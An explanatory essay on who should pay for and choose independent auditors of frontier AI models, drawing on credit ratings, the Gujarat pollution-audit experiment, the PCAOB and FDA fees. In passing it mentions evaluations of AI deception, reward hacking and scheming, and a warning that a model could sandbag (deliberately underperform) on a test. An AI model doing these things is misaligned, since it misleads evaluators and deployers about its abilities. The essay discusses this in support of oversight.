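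Charging investors for credit ratings doesn't guarantee neutral ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position. An investor who owns a bond wants a high rating, much as the bank with a finished product wants a clean audit. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a poor rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

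The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government rate bonds. It reports that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in the crisis. This is good evidence that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence on whether the grades were too generous, because an agency could raise every grade by two steps without changing the order. A deployer comparing two AI models mostly needs the order to be right, but one deciding whether to use any model at all needs to trust the grade itself.

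### A board to pick the rater

Before the financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could approach several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed to end this by giving the choice to a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Investors' representatives would hold a majority of the board's seats. The issuer would still pay, but the board would assign an agency to produce the first rating of each new security.

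The Senate approved the plan, but the final Dodd-Frank Act weakened it. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea first, and then to set up an assignment system as it judged necessary or appropriate. Franken's version was the default unless the SEC decided that an alternative would work better. In December 2012 the SEC's staff recommended more research, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The law firm Orrick summarised the three options in the staff report: an assignment system, changes to an existing disclosure programme, and new ways of paying agencies to encourage accuracy. As a next step, the staff suggested a roundtable for supporters and critics. The SEC held one in 2013 but never wrote the assignment rule.

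The law made inaction easy by letting the SEC decide whether a rule was needed. Critics also had serious objections. An agency guaranteed a share of the work has less reason to improve. A board that wants to favour better agencies has to measure accuracy, which can take years because most bonds don't default. Investors might also treat an officially assigned rating as a government endorsement, while other parts of the same act required regulators to rely less on ratings.

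Under the disclosure programme in the second option, the SEC's Rule 17g-5, an issuer of structured securities must give other rating agencies the information it gives the agency it hires, so that they can publish competing ratings. Few agencies did, which is unsurprising given that nobody was paying for those ratings. Opening an AI model to every qualified evaluator could likewise produce few evaluations if the access came without funding.

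Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, is the standard warning about letting a company both pay and pick its auditor. Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must now choose them. The act also set up an overseer that decides who may audit and can impose fines. Duflo and colleagues write that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

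### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly outside audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator.

The rules limit each team to auditing 15 plants a year, bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off anyone who files false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

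Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These were back-checks, meaning second, independent checks of a sample of an auditor's work.
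4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but the back-checks found 59% of plants over it. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

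Under the old system, the share of readings within the limits, across all pollutants, was 29 percentage points higher in audits than in back-checks. Under the new system, the difference was about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, since particulate readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limits barely moved, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator acted on readings above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when readings were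 less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The new system changed who paid the auditor and who picked them at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also can't isolate the effect of the higher fee or the back-checks. The 80% reduction comes from the last audit season, when auditors were also paid for accuracy, so it reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

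Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the new system. Better auditors volunteering for the new system can't explain this difference within the same firms, and neither can the extra income, which would have helped those firms at both kinds of plant.

The evidence for accuracy pay is weaker. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old. But it began for everyone in the new system at once, at the start of a year, when the researchers also reassigned auditors. Auditors had also learned from the formula's first-year results how the researchers measured accuracy. Any of these changes might explain part of the rise. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a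 recent back-check at one of their plants.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant, and without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an auditor expects $1 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending that work. Honesty then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If back-checkers have a 20% chance of exposing a false report, and losing its licence would cost the auditor $3 million, lying costs $600,000 on average, so the auditor does slightly better by being honest. With a 10% chance of exposure, lying costs only $300,000, and the auditor does better by lying. But if a board assigns the auditor's next job whatever the report concludes, honesty costs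 nothing, and even a 10% chance of exposure is enough to deter lying unless the developer offers a bribe.

Gujarat's system would need changes to suit AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms were available for fairly standard work, and a back-checker could repeat a reading with the same instruments. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how the developer's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. The developer would also have to preserve the version of the model that was audited and the access the auditor had, so that a back-checker could repeat the work.

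The researchers estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and tentatively put its benefit at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to see whether back-checkers eventually collude with auditors. The central pool was funded with money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show who would keep funding such a pool.

### Developers that choose their own evaluators

AI developers usually pick their own auditor, even when they don't pay for the audit. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but she is right that two developers could keep this promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire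 a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or agree on a scope that left out major risks.

OpenAI's first evaluators to work inside the company are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes rules on conflicts, cooling-off periods and publication. Two months earlier, OpenAI had named four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI therefore had a large say in what would be tested and who would test it.

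Transluce's part lasts six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a test to get a good score). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises all four choices but says the pilot falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the access employees have. Many safety researchers made a similar complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

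Good evaluators may well produce useful findings in six weeks. But OpenAI decides whether to invite them back, and that weakness will show only if they find something embarrassing.

### Insurers and certifiers

An insurer could in principle do better, because it pays when the check is wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which is built on this idea, has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and offers insurance alongside certification. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a common audit of a company's security controls. The package includes fresh technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change often.

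The company that wants the certificate normally pays for this kind of audit, so certification is often another form of developer-pays. If the certifier also sells insurance, it still has a reason to be lenient to win customers, but it also has a reason to be strict because it bears the losses. The balance depends on how much of the risk it keeps.

Insurers may also want less checking than society needs. In the example with 40 deployers, each gains $100,000 from the check. If half of that gain comes from avoiding insured losses, an insurer saves $50,000 per customer. An insurer that covered all 40 would save $2 million, just enough to pay for the check, and one that covered ten would save $500,000 and leave the check to someone else. An insurer also reveals part of what it learns whenever it quotes a price, since rivals can see that it has become wary of a model. It doesn't count harm to people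 outside the policy unless a court makes a customer pay for it.

Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, started in the 1890s with support from fire insurers and later came to rely mainly on manufacturers' fees. The rating agencies also moved towards charging the companies they rated. AI certifiers won't necessarily do the same, but the history raises the question of what would keep insurers paying.

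Insurers could instead cover the auditors and charge careless ones higher premiums. Fathom reports that insurers have little basis for doing so for now, because nobody has settled whether the evaluator, the deployer or the developer is liable when a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm.

Evaluators and certifiers already have people in common. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Rajiv Dattani is a board member of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani also co-founded AIUC. The overlap may just reflect a small field, but customers of any of the three would want to know about it.

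### Rules on conflicts of interest

If the developer still picks the auditor, written rules can at least limit whom it picks. The main attempt in AI is AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

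*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the checklist. Its employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses a job that ended last month or a pending offer. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months.

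Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the assessor but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment for that reason alone. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations treat ties to a competitor as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

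Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Asking evaluators about ties from the last four years would add one line to a form and exclude no one. Barring everyone with a recent tie would shrink the pool of evaluators considerably, because much of the expertise comes from the developers.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a company. The company must not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after unflattering findings, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and evaluators from several organisations with different views. It doesn't forbid developers from paying the evaluators, and it lets developers choose them. It doesn't specify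 who would hold the money.

Someone also has to enforce such rules. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business", and that accreditors should therefore oversee the auditors. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would set up accreditation first, because clients can't tell which auditors are competent. But accreditation protects against incompetence better than against favouritism. In Gujarat, the regulator certified the auditors, and many still filed false readings.

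### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that accepts no money from developers still needs their permission to work. METR accepts none, but when it examined OpenAI's o3 model, it warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have hidden its abilities by deliberately doing badly. METR also said it had limited access to information about the model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

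The prospect of future access can influence a report even if no one mentions it. An evaluator whose staff, donors and reputation depend on seeing the newest models has a lot to lose if a developer stops inviting it. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this. A rule can forbid payment for a favourable finding, but it's hard to prove that a developer withheld an invitation because of an unfavourable finding.

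Some evaluators depend more than others on their relationships with developers. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, says that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten Redwood's existence. An organisation with other research to do can more easily publish a harsh report than one that exists to test unreleased models.

Buck also describes the problems an evaluator faces when it tries to counter secrecy through its scores. If it makes its best guess about whatever a developer hides, a developer with bad results can score higher by hiding them. If it gives low marks for secrecy, the developer's staff can dismiss the score as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, at first marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little about it, which made the ratings less credible to some people at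 Google DeepMind. One remedy is to publish two scores, one for what the evaluator found and one for how much it could see.

A stronger remedy is to take the decision about access away from the developer. The Future of Life Institute welcomed European rules on the Commission's power to demand access, up to every level that a developer's own employees have. A contract could partly achieve this by fixing access for several years in advance and letting an outside panel settle disputes. If a reform changes only who pays, the developer keeps control over access, which is its most effective hold over the evaluator.

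### The case for making the developer pay

Defenders of having the developer pay can reply that no other arrangement reliably raises the money. The developer collects revenue from everyone who uses the model and needs checks on the same schedule as its releases. Deployers wait for one another to pay, and insurers are only starting to take an interest. Koivula and Tlaie argue that philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. Credit rating agencies have charged issuers for half a century, and the practice survived a financial crisis that the agencies' own mistakes made worse.

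This is a strong argument, though "only" goes too far. Taxpayers already give the British institute several times METR's budget, although a future government could cut that funding. The argument also overlooks that a company left to itself may pay for a report without paying for a proper check. The plants in Gujarat that bought audits paid, on average, about 60% of what proper audits would have cost. A developer may similarly look for the cheapest report that will satisfy customers and courts. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

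The argument also concerns only who pays, and gives no reason to let the developer pick the auditor. Under Franken's proposal, issuers would still have paid, but a board would have chosen the rating agency. For AI, a board could choose among evaluators who had passed security vetting. The developer could object to a specific conflict of interest, but not to an evaluator's reputation for harshness. The board would also need to set a fee high enough to pay for the work. A developer could refuse to fund auditors it didn't choose, so an arrangement like this probably needs a law or a binding commitment.

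| Who pays | Who picks | Free-riding | Likely bias | Access | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | None among deployers, who pay through the price | Strong, because a harsh auditor may lose the next contract | Good, within limits the developer sets | Bond ratings since the 1970s |
| Developer | Independent board | None among deployers | Weaker, if the board is independent and sets the fee | Needs a law or contract | Franken's proposal |
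| Central pool | Random assignment, with back-checks | Depends on who fills the pool | Lowest in the evidence here | Needs a legal duty, as in Gujarat | The Gujarat experiment |
| Deployers | Deployers | Severe | Towards models they already use | Poor unless the developer agrees | Bond ratings before 1970 |
| Insurers | Insurers | Less severe if a few insurers cover most deployers | Towards accuracy, but only on insured losses | Through contracts, and weak if only deployers are insured | Early Underwriters Laboratories |
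| Taxpayers | Government | None within the country, but other countries benefit free | Towards national or political interests | By law or agreement | The British and American institutes |
| Donors | Developer, by granting access | Donors may wait for one another | Towards keeping access | At the developer's discretion | METR's work with developers |

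## Setting up a common fund

Research money financed the central pool that paid Gujarat's auditors. A permanent pool, or common fund, needs regular contributors and a body that spends their money but that no single contributor controls. Deployers who want only one audit can commission it together (a pooled audit) without a fund. A fund makes more sense when the checks have to be repeated, as with AI models that change every few months.

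Koivula and Tlaie base their model on steam boiler inspection. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. A technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were rare. More than twenty entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now also test cars and medical devices. Boilers were an easier case than AI because an owner who didn't join presumably didn't get his boiler inspected, so he couldn't free-ride.

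### A call for research and a $10 million fund

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many co-authors, recommended that a task force study how to conduct and fund third-party audits of AI, but little money followed. The developers' main joint effort, the AI Safety Fund, began in October 2023. Its contributors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Their contributions total a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

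The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, in April 2024, it paid only for research on models already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In the second, it chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million, about half of the money it had raised. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists grants to Apollo Research, for tools that monitor AI agents for scheming, and to SecureBio, for tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The remaining money will go to narrow research projects.

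These research grants may well make later checks better or cheaper, but none obliges a developer to give an auditor access to an unreleased model. If the fund had spent all its money on checks costing $2 million each, it would have paid for about five in two years.

Brundage has since left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of the most advanced models. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Two fairly specific plans for funding the audits themselves have also appeared. Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund, proposed in July 2025, would collect money from developers by formula. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposed a clearinghouse in September 2026 that companies could opt into.

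### Splitting the bill among 40 deployers

Deployers could also set up a fund of their own. So far each of the 40 has gained the same $100,000 from the $2 million check, so an equal split was the obvious one. Real deployers differ in size. Suppose their gains still add up to $4 million, but as follows:

| Deployers | Gain to each | Bill if all pay equally | Bill in proportion to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
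| 5 large | $380,000 | $50,000 | $190,000 |
| 10 medium | $120,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 25 small | $36,000 | $50,000 | $18,000 |

Letting only members read the report prevents free-riding, but the equal split still fails. The small deployers would each pay $50,000 for something worth $36,000 to them, so they leave. The remaining 15 would then owe about $133,000 each, which is more than the medium deployers gain, so they leave too. The five large deployers would each have to pay $400,000 for a gain of $380,000, so nobody buys the check, even though it was worth twice its price to all the deployers combined.

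If each deployer pays in proportion to its gain, each pays half of what the check is worth to it. But each has a reason to understate its gain. A large bank that claimed a gain of $190,000 instead of $380,000 would cut its bill from $190,000 to about $100,000. The fund would do better to bill on something it can verify, such as what each deployer pays the developer for the model. This is only a rough measure of gain, because a hospital may pay little for a model it uses rarely, but for decisions where a mistake could kill someone.

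Billing by gain doesn't stop free-riding if the report is public. Each exit saves the leaver its whole bill and makes leaving more attractive to the rest:

| Large deployers that have left | Share of its gain each remaining member pays | Medium deployer's bill | Small deployer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $60,000 | $18,000 |
| 1 | 55% | $66,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 62% | $74,000 | $22,000 |
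| 3 | 70% | $84,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 81% | $97,000 | $29,000 |
| 5 | 95% | $114,000 | $34,000 |

In the last row of the table, the check is still barely worth buying for the 35 that remain. If one medium deployer then leaves, the others together gain $1.98 million from a check that costs $2 million, so the fund collapses.

### Pledges with a refund

A minimum-total rule can keep such a group together. Each deployer pledges its share, and the organiser collects the money only if the pledges reach $2 million by a set date. Otherwise no one pays and there is no audit. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding sites have made it familiar.

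The refund removes the risk of paying into a fund that never buys anything. The minimum matters more because it can prevent free riding. If the 40 pledges add up to exactly $2 million and a large bank withdraws its $190,000, there is no report and the bank loses a net gain of $190,000. The bank should therefore pledge as long as it expects the others to. A second stable outcome is that nobody pledges because nobody expects the target to be met, although a deployer that pledges loses nothing if the fund falls short. The economist Alex Tabarrok has proposed that the organiser pay a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short, which gives deployers a reason to pledge even when they expect the fund to fail.

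The fund depends on deployers believing that the organiser will cancel the audit if any of them doesn't pay. But cancelling a $2 million audit because one small deployer withheld its $18,000 would be absurd, and the others would surely cover the gap. Every small deployer can work this out. It may be better to charge only the 15 larger deployers. They gain $3.1 million between them, so they could pay for the whole audit, at about $245,000 for each large deployer and $77,000 for each medium one. A gap of $77,000 or more is harder for the others to cover, and negotiating with 15 legal departments is quicker than with 40. The drawback is that the 25 small deployers would benefit without paying.

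### A levy on developers

The AI Assessment Fund would collect money from the leading AI companies instead. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They assume each company spends $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare with the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. Even a company at the bottom of that range would pay about as much in one year as the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. Philanthropists could also add to the fund.

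Because the levy is a percentage, the fund would grow with the industry without being renegotiated each year. But the amount raised depends heavily on the choice of base. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion. A levy of 0.05% on that revenue would have raised $8.5 million in the quarter, or $34 million over a year at the same pace. That falls within Koivula and Tlaie's range, but a year earlier Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and the same levy would have raised $700,000 that quarter.

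| Base | Result at 0.05% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on general-purpose AI | $9.5 million to $50 million a year, on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion | A developer that rents its computing may report little capital spending, while its landlord pays for data centres that serve other companies' models |
| Revenue | $8.5 million for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 | A developer with a powerful unreleased model and few customers pays almost nothing |
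| Operating profit | Nothing for the same quarter, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million | A developer that spends heavily on growth may never pay |

Revenue is the easiest basis for a levy to verify, because accountants already audit it. Capital spending is more closely tied to how powerful a model is, but somebody has to decide how much of a data centre counts as "general-purpose AI", and a company with a cloud business would have an incentive to dispute the answer. The cost of the computing used for training, whether owned or rented, would probably track risk best. Developers treat that figure as secret, so they would have to disclose it in confidence. A revenue levy with a minimum payment for anyone who trains a model above a certain size might be a reasonable compromise.

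Developers could pass the levy on to deployers, but a deployer that spends $1 million a year on the model would pay at most $500 more. The deployers' own fund asked even small members for $18,000 because it split the cost of one check among 40 organisations, whereas a levy on revenue spreads the cost over all the developer's customers.

### Joining by choice

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal depends on developers agreeing to join, as does the clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. Congress would create the clearinghouse as a federal body that accredits auditors against minimum standards and assigns them to audits. Only companies that opted in would pay fees to support it. The memo also recommends steady funding for new audit firms, which seems right given how few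 organisations can examine a frontier model now. If a fund suddenly collected $100 million a year, there might not be enough qualified people to spend it on.

An opt-in fee can work if members get something outsiders can't, in this case a report from an auditor they didn't choose. Customers and insurers should trust that report more than one from an auditor the developer picked. But the developers with the worst problems have the least reason to join. Staying out looks normal if only two developers join, but if most do, customers may start to ask why the others haven't, which makes staying out harder. A minimum-membership rule could therefore also help here, with each developer signing on condition that, say, four of the six largest do.

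### The levy behind American company audits

The alternative is to make everyone pay. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors, gets most of its money from the companies whose accounts its registered auditors examine. A levy called the accounting support fee provides $306.0 million of its $362.1 million budget for 2026. Listed companies and investment funds pay $280.3 million of the levy, and brokers and dealers pay the rest (figures from Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

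The PCAOB sets the total first, then divides it among the companies that pay in proportion to their average market value over the previous year. A company whose share price doubles may pay no more than before if the others' prices double too. Companies worth $75 million or less owe nothing. Investment funds worth $500 million or less also owe nothing, and larger funds count at a tenth of their value.

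The levy falls mostly on companies that can afford it. In its early days, more than 8,500 companies received a notice. The largest 1,000 paid 87% of the money, and just under two-thirds of companies paid $1,000 or less (Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*).

Failing to pay the fee breaks the law, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* page. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a company has 30 days to pay before interest of 6% a year begins. Until it has paid both the fee and the interest, its auditor may not give its accounts a clean opinion, with a single exception for when the company needs the opinion for an official filing. A company can contest a bill it believes is wrong, and its auditor may sign in the meantime. A law on AI could similarly forbid accredited auditors to sign off a model while its developer owes money to the fund.

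The PCAOB is a more useful precedent for how a common fund could collect money than for how it could spend it. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, whereas the AI Assessment Fund would pay for the audits.

A levy also doesn't make the body that receives it independent of politics. The SEC, the American financial regulator, must approve the PCAOB's budget and fee every year, and the law caps the fee at the budgeted expenses. For 2026 the fee fell by 18%, and the PCAOB planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 and its chair's pay by 52%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* links the cuts to SEC pressure, though it does not consider the 9.4% budget cut major. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the levy "functions as a tax" and called for careful stewardship, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The SEC's *Order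 Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) also withholds $20.6 million under automatic federal spending cuts, although the money came from companies rather than taxpayers.

Some of this control is good, because a body that can bill thousands of companies should answer to someone. But direct government oversight would also expose the clearinghouse to partisan influence through its budget. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to such influence.

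### Drug-review fees and the influence of those who pay

American drug companies have paid for the review of their own products since 1992. A company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in fiscal year 2027 pays $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application. A small business can ask for a waiver on its first application. The agency expects base revenue of about $1.5 billion from these fees in 2027 (RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*).

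Parts of this design would suit AI. A company pays the application fee when it applies, so the agency gets the money whether or not it approves the drug. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the law sets the rates so that application fees bring in 20% of the revenue and annual fees 80%. The agency calculates the fees from a total for the year, so approving one more drug mainly spreads that total over more products. With the same split, an AI fund that needed $20 million a year could collect $4 million from ten new models, at $400,000 each, and $16 million from annual charges. The annual charges would still pay for auditors in a year with few releases.

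Critics worry about how dependent the FDA has become on industry fees. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that industry's share of the budget for reviewing branded and generic drugs rose from 27% in 1993 to 75% in 2017. The fee is compulsory, so no single company can threaten the FDA by withholding it, but the industry as a whole has more leverage because the law behind the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency and the companies negotiate in private over how the agency will use the money, and send Congress a letter with the terms.

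The FDA has to hold separate meetings with patients, consumers and other outsiders during the renewal talks. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) examines the minutes of 22 such meetings over three renewals. Patient and disease groups were the largest category each time, but 45 of the 54 attendees the researchers checked for the latest renewal had ties to the drug industry. Only one insurer or other organisation that pays for patients' drugs took part in any of the three rounds. The researchers conclude that the meetings work mainly as listening sessions.

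This evidence concerns who takes part in the talks and doesn't show that the FDA approved a bad drug because of the fees. Faster reviews, which the agency credits partly to the fees, also help patients. Abolishing the fees wouldn't end industry's influence either. In one study that *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites, 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs later worked or consulted for drug companies. A law that creates an AI levy could easily avoid the weakness in the FDA's process by leaving out the expiry date, as Congress did with the PCAOB's fee, or by giving deployers and the public a vote in any talks on renewal. The European Union offers another model by charging very large online platforms for their own supervision.

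### Who spends the money

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund, not the company being examined, would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would publish criteria for assessors, such as experience in adversarial testing and good internal security, and a list of approved methods that could change as the technology does. Assessors would switch to examining a different company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

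The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control of their reports and to disclose their methods and the kind of access they had. Because the fund pays for the evaluations, it is well placed to write these conditions into its contracts as well. Its membership agreement would also have to require each developer to admit the assessors the fund sends.

A common fund can lose its independent administrator, as the AI Safety Fund did. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, originally ran the fund, an arrangement that Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent. In June 2025, the month before they published, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members had contributed the companies' share of the money, now manages the fund itself. There is no sign that it has favoured its members, and it has less reason to do so with a research fund than it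 would with an audit fund. But a fund that pays for audits should name a successor in its founding rules, because the contributors are the most likely to be available to take over if the administrator closes.

The board also has to decide what to buy. Full audits of individual models are the obvious choice, but shared tools and test sets need money too, and Catalini and colleagues urge policymakers to treat such infrastructure as a "foundational" public good. Contributors may resist, because a developer that has paid $10 million will want its own model audited and may care little about a test set that helps a rival. The board could settle this by setting the shares in advance, for example 70% for audits, 20% for shared tools and 10% for checking whether developers fixed the problems auditors found.

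### When a member leaves

No single PCAOB payer is large enough to matter much, but a common fund for AI checks would depend on a handful of leading developers. Suppose three of them share a budget of $20 million, enough for ten checks, in proportion to their revenues, and pay $12 million, $5 million and $3 million. If the largest leaves, the other two have to pay $12.5 million and $7.5 million, two and a half times as much as before, and may well leave too. If the fund instead charges a fixed percentage of revenue, the other two pay the same as before, but the budget falls to $8 million, enough for four checks.

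Charging members a percentage seems safer for a voluntary fund with few members, and raising a fixed total seems safer for a compulsory fund with many. In either case, rules about board seats can't remove the largest member's influence over the fund, because if that member can leave right after a harsh report, the board knows this before the audit starts.

Long notice periods weaken a member's threat to leave. Members could commit for three years at a time and pay the first year's contribution into a reserve, so that the fund can finish any audit it has begun. The PCAOB has a simpler rule. It bills every company that is listed on a particular day of the year, so a company that delists the day after still owes the full amount, while one that delists the day before owes nothing. This works because no company would leave the stock market to avoid the fee, but a developer facing a $12 million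 bill might leave a common fund just before the billing date.

An AI fund should limit refunds at least as strictly as the FDA does. The FDA returns 75% of the fee if a company withdraws its application before the agency accepts it for review. After that, the company gets money back only if the agency has done no substantial work, and the agency's decision is final. Without such limits, a developer worried by the auditors' early questions could withdraw its model halfway through the audit and recover its payment.

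### Antitrust law

Competitors who pool money have to talk to each other, and American antitrust law limits what they may agree on. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing and pooling resources among the useful kinds of cooperation that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter.

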